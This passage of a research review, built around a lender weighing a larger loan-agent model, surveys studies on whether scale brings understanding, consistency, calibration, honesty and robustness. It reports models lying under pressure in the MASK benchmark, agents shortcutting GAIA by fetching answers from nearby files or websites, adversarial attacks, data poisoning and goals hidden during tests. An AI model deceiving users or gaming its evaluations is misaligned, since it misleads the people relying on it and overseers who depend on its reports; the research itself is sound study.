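A human underwriter who sees a £2,000 bonus on a December payslip knows that January's pay will be lower. The lender has no written rule about bonuses and relies on the underwriter to know what a payslip means. It would like to rely on the agent's language model in the same way.

Whether more training compute produces understanding is a separate question from whether anyone could certify it. A larger model might understand payslips perfectly even though no test could show it, or a good test might exist that every larger model fails. To refute the strong separation view on understanding, someone would have to show both that compute produces understanding and that an outsider can confirm it.

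### What a driving test leaves out

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) distinguishes behavioural from cognitive properties. Behavioural properties, such as safety and security, concern what an agent does, so people can define them by its inputs and outputs and test for them. Cognitive properties concern what the agent knows and how it reasons. Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on checking software, thinks nobody yet knows how to define cognitive properties rigorously for current AI.

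He uses dishonesty as an example. An agent *x* is dishonest if says(*x*, *p*) ∧ knows(*x*, ¬*p*), meaning that it asserts *p* while its knowledge store records *p* as false. Suppose the loan agent tells an applicant that it refused the loan because of low income, when the real reason was the applicant's district. The agent lied only if it knew the real reason. An auditor could look this up in a program that keeps an explicit list of facts and reasons. A neural network keeps no such list, so the auditor has no agreed way to evaluate the "knows" part of the formula.

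The same difficulty affects exams. When a person passes a driving test, the examiner assumes they also have a mental model of traffic and some awareness of what other drivers intend. Sifakis argues that passing shows only that an AI system can produce the expected behaviour under test conditions. He cites simulation experiments in which AI drivers coped with a difficult scenario but failed in an easier one, so testing only the hardest cases isn't enough.

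Sifakis proposes building agents around an explicit store of knowledge that auditors can read. He acknowledges that the knowledge could still be wrong and that the agent might not act on it. He also calls the hope that reasoning will emerge from scale a "technically unfounded gamble", but his only source for this is a personal communication.

### Can text alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that scale cannot produce understanding. It runs as follows:

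1. A language model is a system that learns only by predicting strings of text.
2. Meaning is the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate.
3. The training text contains the language but not the intentions.
4. A learner that sees only one side of a relation cannot learn the relation.
5. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it reads.

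Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable and follows the messages between two people. The octopus may learn which replies usually follow which messages, but it has never seen the things on land that the messages are about. Their second example is a system that reads a huge amount of computer code but never sees a program run. They doubt that it could work out what the programs do.

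The main reply to Bender and Koller is that text contains clues about what it refers to. Programmers often write checks such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", and most of these checks pass, so a system that reads enough of them could infer what the equals sign does. Ordinary language has similar clues because people mostly try to say true things. Bender and Koller discuss this reply themselves, and *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) also raises it.

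Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much such clues can teach. They imagine a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets a true answer. After finitely many questions, the learner must describe each expression well enough for someone to tell, in each context, which expressions have the same value.

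If each expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in arithmetic, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and labels each expression with the position of the first string that has the same value. "2+6" and "8" then get the same label, and "9" gets a different one.

When values depend on context, the learner can fail. Merrill and colleagues construct programs that check whether a number *n* is below a hidden limit, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner asks about many values of *n*, the largest being 40,000, and all of them are below the limit. A limit of 40,001 and an infinite limit would both give these answers, so the learner's description is the same in both cases. In one of them, it is wrong about every number above 40,000.

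This theorem supports Bender and Koller less than it seems to. A person who could run these programs, but only a finite number of times, would face the same problem, so the obstacle is finite evidence, not a lack of contact with the world. If *n* never exceeds 100,000, about 17 well-chosen questions are enough to find the limit. Merrill and colleagues also count a single error in any context as failure, although people who understand a language make mistakes. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar limitation to apply.

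The definition of a language model is also out of date. Developers now train models on images too, and reward them for code that runs and proofs that a checker accepts. The AI that rewrote the zlib library in Lean and proved it correct had clearly learned a lot about what code does. Bender and Koller could consistently reply that it learned this from more than text, but then their argument does not apply to the models the lender can buy. A certifier would also have nothing to measure if their argument is right, because no test score could count for or against a model trained only on text.

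### Exams written for people

A short exam can show that a person understands something because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes this limit on misunderstandings a condition for valid exams.

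Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant string, such as a definition or an example, as right or wrong. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that no person can answer correctly without the correct interpretation, *f*\*. An exam built for people is a valid test of models if models and people share a set of possible interpretations. If models can misunderstand in ways that people never do, a model may answer the whole keystone correctly and still have the wrong *f*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

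To see whether they do, the researchers asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still misclassified about 28 per cent of examples, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

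Requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, made success on further examples only modestly more likely. But people can also explain what a sonnet is and still write a bad one. Mancoridis and colleagues use examples to argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but a measured human error rate would be more convincing.

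The study also tested whether models agree with themselves. In one test, a model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether it was one. On an inconsistency scale where 1 is as bad as guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a newer model that reasons before answering, scored 0.03. In another test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded the answers. On this test, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, at 0.66 against 0.46. A newer model can therefore improve greatly on one sign of understanding without improving on another.

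The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with current ones, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often a model bought today would make mistakes. The condition for a valid exam still applies. If the agent perfectly explains the rule that repayments may not exceed 40 per cent of income, the lender can't infer that the agent will apply it, though it could infer this of a new employee.

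### Looking for a map inside the model

A model can predict accurately without a coherent picture of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time because columns are rarely full.

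Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using shortest routes, slightly varied shortest routes or random walks. They then applied two stricter tests, which measured whether a model allowed the same onward journeys after two routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination, and different ones after routes that led to different situations. Every model did badly on at least one test. When the researchers forced 1 per cent of turns away from the model's choice, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99 to 66 per cent. The map they reconstructed from the random-walk model's directions contained impossible streets. They concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map.

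Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same random-walk model and found an accurate map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity and edit that activity to "move" the taxi. After these edits, the model chose the right turn for the new position in most trials at 94 per cent of the intersections tested, so it was using the map.

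| Training routes | Legal next turn | Score for treating the same situation alike | Intersections readable inside the model with at least 90 per cent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100 per cent | 0.10 | 13 per cent |
| Varied shortest | about 100 per cent | 0.05 | 17 per cent |
| Random walks | about 100 per cent | 0.50 | 99.6 per cent |

The behavioural tests correctly detected a fault in the random-walk model but did not identify the cause, which was that the model lost track of the current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and on long, unfamiliar routes the signal for the current one weakens until the signal for another is stronger. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

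The model had an accurate map and used it, yet still made an illegal turn on 8.5 per cent of rides in this test. So even if the loan agent were certified to "understand" payslips, the lender would not know how often it misreads them. Beckmann and colleagues could also check the model's map against the real Manhattan, but nobody has a complete account of what payslips mean to check the loan agent against.

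The taxi models give little evidence that size produces understanding. The varied-shortest model was as large as the random-walk model but had a much worse map, so the training data mattered more than size. A narrower random-walk model also navigated better than the large one, keeping to real streets on 96.7 per cent of rides.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test with planets. They trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of gravitational force and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, all wrong, including one that didn't include distance. A simple method given the true positions, speeds and masses recovered Newton's law every time.

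*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) fixed this by changing the design. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols and had to learn which were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their model continuous coordinates, added noise during training and limited its input to the most recent positions. It then learned to represent forces. When the input included more past positions, the model instead fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. In small experiments on how well a model learns the layout of space, more data helped, but widening the model's internal representation beyond about eight dimensions hardly helped.

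Evidence from large language models is thinner. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. The score for telling different situations apart rose from 0.23 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 to 0.57 for the 70-billion-parameter version, but the two versions scored about the same for treating equivalent situations alike. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, and asked for the remaining values. Most answers were poor, but the prompt did not say that the values were forces. More capable models have since replaced all the models tested in both studies.

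### If performance is all there is

On the functional view, a system needs only to perform well enough across a wide enough range of situations to count as understanding. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge machines by their conversation. Mancoridis and colleagues' definition is also functional, since a model whose *f* matches *f*\* on every relevant string has the correct interpretation, whatever goes on inside it.

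Sifakis objects by citing the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them. Defenders of the functional view reply that the whole system understands, even though the person does not. No test of the answers could settle this dispute, because both sides agree on what the answers would be.

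The lender needs to know whether the agent will handle payslips unlike those in the test, but it doesn't need to settle whether the agent understands. Views of understanding differ on what evidence from a larger model would help the lender find out.

| View | Evidence that would count | Obstacle to certifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | None from a model trained only on text | The argument supplies no test for other models |
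| Sifakis | Readable knowledge that demonstrably guides decisions | Current models have no explicit store of it |
| Mancoridis and colleagues | Exam success, once people know how the model can misunderstand | Nobody can list a model's possible misunderstandings |
| Beckmann and colleagues | An accurate internal map that the model uses reliably | The checker needs the weights and the true map |
| Functional view | Fewer failures over a wider range, including reworded and unusual cases | Someone must define the range and sample it |

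Only the functional view gives an outsider something to measure on any model today. But a test based on it certifies only that the model is reliable on a stated range of payslips, whereas people value understanding mainly because it helps with cases nobody thought to list. Internal evidence might justify some confidence beyond that range, but so far researchers have obtained it mostly for small models of worlds they already understood.

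### Answers that nobody understands

Certification can also succeed completely without giving people any understanding of their own. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

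*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by Tao. An AI produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval, but no human understands how the AI found it. Critics replied that a dying patient would gladly take the treatment. Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thinks defenders of understanding lose this argument when they present understanding as a pleasant state of mind. She is more concerned with what happens when something goes wrong. The AI might have exploited a weakness in the trial, and then someone would have to work out what the result depended on.

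Her argument is stronger for medicine than for mathematics. If a sound kernel has accepted a proof of the right statement, human insight adds little reason to believe it. But a clinical trial covers a limited group of patients for a limited time. A doctor who knows how a treatment works can suspect that it will be dangerous alongside another drug, even if nobody in the trial took both.

Mathematicians still need insight to use a proof's ideas elsewhere. They can sometimes gain it after the proof has been produced, as Ryan Williams's team did with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that took expert time as well as compute. The lender would also need staff time if an applicant challenged a refusal, because someone would have to find out what the decision rested on and be able to defend or reverse it.

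## Do larger models behave more reliably, honestly and securely?

The lender can measure how the agent behaves without settling the question of understanding. If a larger model made more consistent decisions, made fewer false statements and resisted fraud better, it might be worth the money even if its inner workings remained unclear. Researchers have compared smaller and larger models on all of these properties, and the larger ones do better on some, no better on others, and worse in a few tests.

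Some researchers measure scale by a model's parameter count or estimated training compute, while others compare older models with newer ones. Newer models usually took more compute to train, but their developers also changed the data and the post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model follows instructions. A comparison by release date therefore can't isolate the effect of scale alone.

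### The same task, five times

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In the second, τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests for refunds or booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24.

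They calculated twelve measures. Some concern consistency, such as whether repeated runs end the same way and cost about the same. Others concern robustness to faulty tools and reworded instructions, how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success, and how often and how badly it breaks rules.

To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, calculated (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results over all tasks. Suppose two agents each decide ten loan applications five times. One always gets the same eight right and the same two wrong, while the other gets each application right in four of the five runs. Both are right 80 per cent of the time, but the first scores 1 and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

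If the variable agent wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant can submit the same file again and will probably get the loan. Yet the lender might still prefer this agent, because running it several times and taking the majority decision can correct its independent mistakes. Repeated runs can't correct the steady agent's mistakes on the two files it always gets wrong.

Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little over the 24 months, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents handled tool failures introduced by the researchers well, but many still did worse when instructions were reworded. The newest models broke far fewer rules, though the most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent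 as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the live version of these results, still listed the same 15 models in November 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra.

The tracker's leaderboard suggests a closer link between capability and reliability than the phrase "small improvements" implies. The least accurate agent completed 16.7 per cent of tasks and scored 0.69 for reliability, while the most reliable agent completed 74.6 per cent and scored 0.87. Because the reliability score can't exceed 1, the gains are better compared by how far each agent fell short of perfect. The most reliable agent's shortfall in reliability was 58 per cent smaller than the least accurate agent's, and the share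 of tasks it failed to complete was 70 per cent smaller. The six most reliable agents were also the six most accurate.

However, an agent that nearly always fails also scores high on consistency. The agent with 16.7 per cent accuracy scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the fourteen more accurate agents. Five runs per task are also too few to estimate the score accurately. An agent with a true 50 per cent chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

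The most worrying figure for the lender measures how well an agent can tell which tasks it is likely to fail. The lender could tolerate many mistakes if the agent flagged doubtful files for a person to review. The score is the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed, and random guessing gives 0.5. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard scored 0.54, and the best score was 0.75. Newer models did better on τ-bench, but on GAIA they showed no clear improvement and some got worse.

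The main weakness of this evidence is that it mostly compares models by release date, and their developers rarely publish their size. It also comes from only two benchmarks, with one way of running the agents on each. An early version of the consistency score mistakenly gave four successes out of five a zero, the same as an even split between success and failure. Four readers independently noticed the error. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA tasks from a nearby file or public websites, and that many had gone straight to such a site. They have corrected the score and blocked the routes they found.

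### Reworded questions

Two applicants in the same position will describe it differently, and the lender wants the same decision for both. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) put questions from four benchmarks to 13 models in several wordings. An AI model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic filters removed those that changed the meaning. People then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92 to 98 per cent of cases that both versions meant exactly the same thing.

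Rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points but changed many individual answers. The researchers calculated a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which a model's result for the original wording differed from its most common result across all wordings. A result could be correct, incorrect or, on the factual benchmarks, "not attempted". Their clearest evidence on size comes from Qwen3, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

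| Benchmark | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 17.7% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 23.3% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 21.9% | 19.0% | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 9.1% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 15.0% |

Larger models were steadier on three of the benchmarks, although the 32-billion-parameter model was slightly less steady than the 14-billion-parameter one. The SimpleQA row starts low because the smallest model answered none of the questions correctly, so its results could vary only between wrong answers and failures to answer.

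An overall accuracy score can hide this instability completely. On TruthfulQA, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was equally accurate on the original wordings and by majority vote, yet the two results differed on 23 per cent of questions. GPT-4.1 got 94 per cent of the school maths questions right as originally worded, but on 15 per cent of the questions it was right for some wordings and wrong for others.

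Imperfect paraphrases may explain some of the best models' remaining mismatches, since their mismatch rates on maths are about as low as the share of pairs that people did not accept as equivalent. But Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions after a stricter check, and the improvement from the smallest models to mid-sized ones is too large for bad paraphrases to explain. Greater size seems to make a model less sensitive to wording, even if it doesn't make repeated runs of an agent more alike.

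### Random and systematic mistakes

A model that gives a different wrong answer each time poses a different problem from one that always gives the same wrong answer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by sampling at least 30 answers to most questions and splitting the error into parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias comes from consistent mistakes and variance from inconsistent ones. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.02 and 0.03. Error-incoherence rises from 25 to 60 per cent, although the larger model's bias and variance are both much lower.

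Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 and three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance.

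The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics thought this went much too far, pointing out that a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent, and that an excellent model with a few random slips counts as incoherent. They also argued that models may reason longer on questions where several answers look plausible, so the trend might reflect the questions more than the models. These measurements would also fail to detect a wrong goal that a model hid during tests.

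These objections seriously weaken the forecast about advanced AI. The measurements are still useful to a lender, because repeated runs expose random mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. If five runs on one file disagree, a person can review it. Averaging repeated runs can also reduce random mistakes. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. They warn that this works poorly for actions that can't be undone, so the lender would have to combine the answers before paying out the loan.

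### Errors that build up in a long answer

A loan agent may have to write several paragraphs to explain a refusal. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied how accuracy changes over the course of long answers in 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families. The models wrote from memory on three benchmarks: biographies (FActScore), open-ended topics (LongFact++), and people and things that had come up in real chatbot conversations (WildHallucinations). Claude then split each answer into claims and looked for evidence for each one on the web or in a fixed collection of pages.

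Larger models started their answers more accurately, but their error rate then grew faster. Chakrabarti measures this growth relative to the starting rate, as (*p*<sub>end</sub> − *p*<sub>start</sub>) / *p*<sub>start</sub>, where *p* is the share of claims without support. By this measure, a rise from 10 to 20 per cent and a rise from 40 to 80 per cent are both increases of 100 per cent.

The table gives the results for Qwen3 on open-ended topics. Increasing the starting rate by the relative rise gives an approximate rate for the end of the answer.

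| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Unsupported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% | 48% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% | 41% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% | 35% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% | 31% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% | 25% |

The largest model decays fastest by this measure, yet it makes fewer errors at the end of an answer than the smallest two make at the start. In percentage points, the error rate rises most for the 4-billion-parameter model and somewhat less for the three larger ones. Chakrabarti's opening sentence, "Bigger language models are less reliable", is wrong if reliability means making fewer errors. Across the three families and three benchmarks, the overall share of supported claims rose in 22 of the 24 steps from one model to the next larger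 one. Both exceptions are steps from 14 to 32 billion parameters in Qwen3.

The relative measure also favours bad models, because an error rate that starts high has little room to rise. On biographies, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got about 90 per cent of its opening claims wrong, so its relative rise could not exceed 11 per cent. The 32-billion-parameter model's error rate started at about 14 per cent and could have risen sevenfold. The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in decay with scale, comes from comparing these two models.

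Chakrabarti also reports changes in the odds of an error, which have no such ceiling. On open-ended topics, the odds grew over an answer by a factor of about 1.5 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.1 in the largest. The largest OLMo and Llama models also decayed faster than the smallest on this benchmark, but they decayed more slowly on biographies.

One mistake also makes another more likely. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the smallest Qwen3 model made an error 74 per cent of the time after a supported claim and 80 per cent of the time after an unsupported one. The 8-billion-parameter model made an error 29 and 50 per cent of the time, respectively. The larger model made fewer errors in both cases, but a first mistake raised its risk of another by 21 percentage points, compared with 6 for the smallest model.

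Chakrabarti explains this by comparing each model with a larger one, usually from the same family. For each candidate token (a word or piece of a word), their disagreement, δ, is the log of the smaller model's probability minus the log of the larger model's. The average of δ² equals the square of the average δ plus the variance of δ. The smaller model can't compute this variance on its own, because it depends on the larger model's probabilities. When the smaller model makes a false claim, both its own uncertainty and the variance jump. Its uncertainty loses half of the jump within about one token, while the variance takes three to five. The model is therefore confident again while it is still likely to go wrong.

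Many error detectors rely on the model's own uncertainty. Semantic entropy, a common method, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and treats wide disagreement as a warning. Chakrabarti found that in Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, average semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower on errors that directly followed another error than on the first error in a run. These follow-on errors were also almost four times as numerous as first errors. A detector with a fixed threshold will therefore tend to miss more of them, although Chakrabarti did not measure what share a working detector would miss. The lender could not rely on the model's confidence to tell whether a paragraph is correct.

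In another experiment, Chakrabarti used the larger model to reduce the variance of the disagreement without changing its average. This removed 35 to 74 per cent of the later unsupported claims in six models. But the method needs the stronger model at every step, and a company that already uses the strongest model available has no stronger one to compare it with.

The study's main weakness is that Claude judged the claims and no person checked a sample of its judgements. The models also answered without extended reasoning. The study doesn't cover working from supplied documents, which is mostly what a loan agent does.

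### Confidence in its own answers

Evidence on stated confidence is more favourable to larger models. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for an answer and a confidence *s* between 0 and 1. Their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) gives a model *s* points for a correct answer and *s* + ln(1 − *s*) for a wrong one. A model that is 90 per cent confident gains 0.9 points if right and loses 1.4 if wrong. At 99 per cent confidence, it loses 3.6 points if wrong.

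The formula comes from imagining users with different attitudes to risk. A user with threshold *t* accepts an answer only if *s* is at least *t*. An accepted answer scores 1 if it is right and −*t*/(1 − *t*) if it is wrong, so a user who demands 90 per cent confidence loses nine times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. BAS is the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

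Among the models with known parameter counts, larger ones tended to score higher. Mistral's small, medium and large models scored −1.63, −1.26 and −1.09 on obscure facts, and −1.68, −1.42 and −0.31 on competition maths. On medical exam questions, the medium model did best.

Some of this improvement comes from higher accuracy. Even with perfectly honest confidence, a model that is right half the time scores 0.15 on average, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.67. Mistral's stated confidence also improved somewhat with size. On obscure facts, the average gap between its confidence and its actual success narrowed from 83 percentage points to 69 and then 64, which is still very large.

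All twelve models scored below zero on obscure facts, so a user would on average have done better to ignore their answers. More capable models did not always score higher. On competition maths, GPT-4o was right more than twice as often as Mistral's small model, but it scored −5.06 because it was so confident in its wrong answers.

Simple corrections improved scores more than size did. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored −2.97 on obscure facts. When Wu and colleagues asked it for three possible answers with a probability for each, its score rose to −0.25. When they instead adjusted its stated confidence to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions, its score rose to 0.02. That is barely better than never answering, but the model was no longer severely overconfident. The lender could make the same adjustment using its past loans, as long as new applicants resemble old ones.

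### Agreement with people's moral judgements

As models get larger, their moral preferences also move closer to the human average, though slowly. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as the number of people in danger, their age and whether they are crossing legally. Takemoto calculated the weight each model gave to each factor, then measured the distance *D* between the model's nine weights and the human ones.

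Across 75 model versions with 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters, the distance from people's preferences followed *D* ∝ *S*<sup>−0.10</sup>, where *S* is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large was therefore about 21 per cent closer to those preferences, and halving the distance would take about 1,000 times as many parameters. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance between models. The trend held after Takemoto allowed for model family, release date and extended reasoning. Models that reasoned at length before answering were closer to people's preferences, especially among smaller models.

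This is good evidence of a trend but weak evidence of trustworthiness, because people's average preference is not necessarily the right standard. Social status and gender are among the nine factors, and a lender would not want its agent to weigh them as people do. The results also cover only the models' answers about what a car should do in imaginary crashes. Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has tested whether a smaller distance leads to better moral judgement in practice.

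### Lying and being wrong

A model that knows more will make fewer false statements even if it is just as willing to deceive. If the lender's agent answers a neutral question by saying that 10 per cent of last year's loans defaulted, but writes that only 4 per cent did when its manager asks for a reassuring press release, it has lied. If it had said 4 per cent both times, the press release would have been inaccurate but honest.

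*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used this distinction to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It contains 1,500 human-written scenarios, each with a fact and a situation that creates pressure to misstate it. The researchers first asked a model about the fact at least three times in neutral terms to establish what it "believed", meaning only that it answered consistently. They then applied the pressure and checked whether the model's statement contradicted that belief. An AI judge extracted the claims from the answers. The automatic results matched human labels on 86 per cent of 150 examples.

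Ren and colleagues tested ten leading models of early 2025 and found that they lied in 27 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63 per cent (Grok 2) of scenarios. They then compared honesty with training compute across 27 models from five families. Compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy, where 1 means identical rankings, and −0.60 with honesty, so models with more compute tended to lie more.

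This doesn't show that scale makes models dishonest. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, and a model can lie in this test only if it has a consistent belief to contradict. A small model with consistent beliefs in only half of the scenarios can lie in at most half of them, so ignorance improves its score. Other ways of scoring honesty gave slightly weaker negative correlations. The result is therefore good evidence that honesty did not improve with compute, and weaker evidence that it got worse. Developers also trained the 27 models in different ways, and Ren and colleagues think these choices, not scale alone, probably explain the high scores.

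A reduction in false statements is weak evidence of greater honesty. OpenAI linked the scaling behind GPT-4.5 to fewer hallucinations, but the model lied in 43.5 per cent of the MASK scenarios, compared with 44.5 per cent for the older GPT-4o. Instructing models to be honest improved honesty more, by about 12 per cent, but many lies remained. These figures don't cover the models of late 2026, which may have had much more training aimed at honesty.

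### Attacks and poisoned data

Fraudsters look for inputs that make an agent fail. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models are not reliably harder to attack unless their developers add safety training. Without it, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others.

Size helps more when developers use adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, and they were often better at resisting a new kind of attack. But they needed more compute to reach the same level of resistance, presumably because each example takes more compute to process in a larger model.

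Attackers can also use more compute, and their success rate rose smoothly when they did. At the sizes studied, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their compute, although the attackers' advantage shrank as models grew. It is unknown whether that advantage would disappear in much larger models.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Attacks on larger models took more compute, but the models did not become correspondingly harder to break, and the benefit varied with the type of attack. The extra compute may deter a fraudster who wants one small loan, but is less likely to deter a gang that can reuse a successful attack on hundreds of applications.

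Bowen and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger models were more susceptible to data poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples into the training set. This matters for a lender that keeps training its agent on applicants' documents, because some applicants have a reason to plant such examples.

### The evidence by property

The studies of rewording, random mistakes and long answers all used the same six Qwen3 models for their main size comparisons, so a peculiarity of those models could affect all of these results. No study here varied compute while keeping post-training the same, and some apparent gains in safety may reflect only greater capability. The ratings below account for these limits.

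| Property | Direction with scale | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | No clear improvement; small models often do as well | Moderate; two benchmarks |
| Same result for reworded questions | Better, with little or no gain above 14 billion parameters | Moderate; mainly one family |
| Share of error that is random | Lower on easy questions, level or higher on hard ones | Weak; noisy on hard questions |
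| Factual errors in a whole answer | Fewer | Strong for models up to 32 billion parameters |
| Growth of errors within an answer | Often faster relative to the start, but not on every benchmark | Moderate; depends on the measure |
| Match between confidence and success | Better, but severe overconfidence remains | Moderate; few models of known size |
| Recognising which tasks it will fail | Mixed | Weak; compares models mainly by release date |
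| Agreement with average moral preferences | Slowly better | Strong for the trend, weak as a sign of trustworthiness |
| Honesty under pressure | No improvement, possibly worse | Moderate; models from early 2025 or before |
| Resistance to attack without safety training | Inconsistent | Moderate; mostly small models |
| Learning to resist attacks | Needs fewer examples but more compute | Weak; one study |
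| Resistance to poisoned data | Worse | Weak; one study |

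## Do larger models become easier or harder to check?

A larger loan agent may make fewer mistakes than a smaller one but leave the lender with worse evidence about it, much as Pachocki reported of Astra. The lender can look for evidence in the agent's written reasoning, its test results, the network's internals or a supervising model's assessments, and scale affects each of these differently.

### Editing one step of the reasoning

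An auditor can learn about a model's decision from its written reasoning, or chain of thought, only if the answer depends on what the steps say. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested whether it does in 25 open-weight models, using a puzzle for which a short program can work out every correct step.

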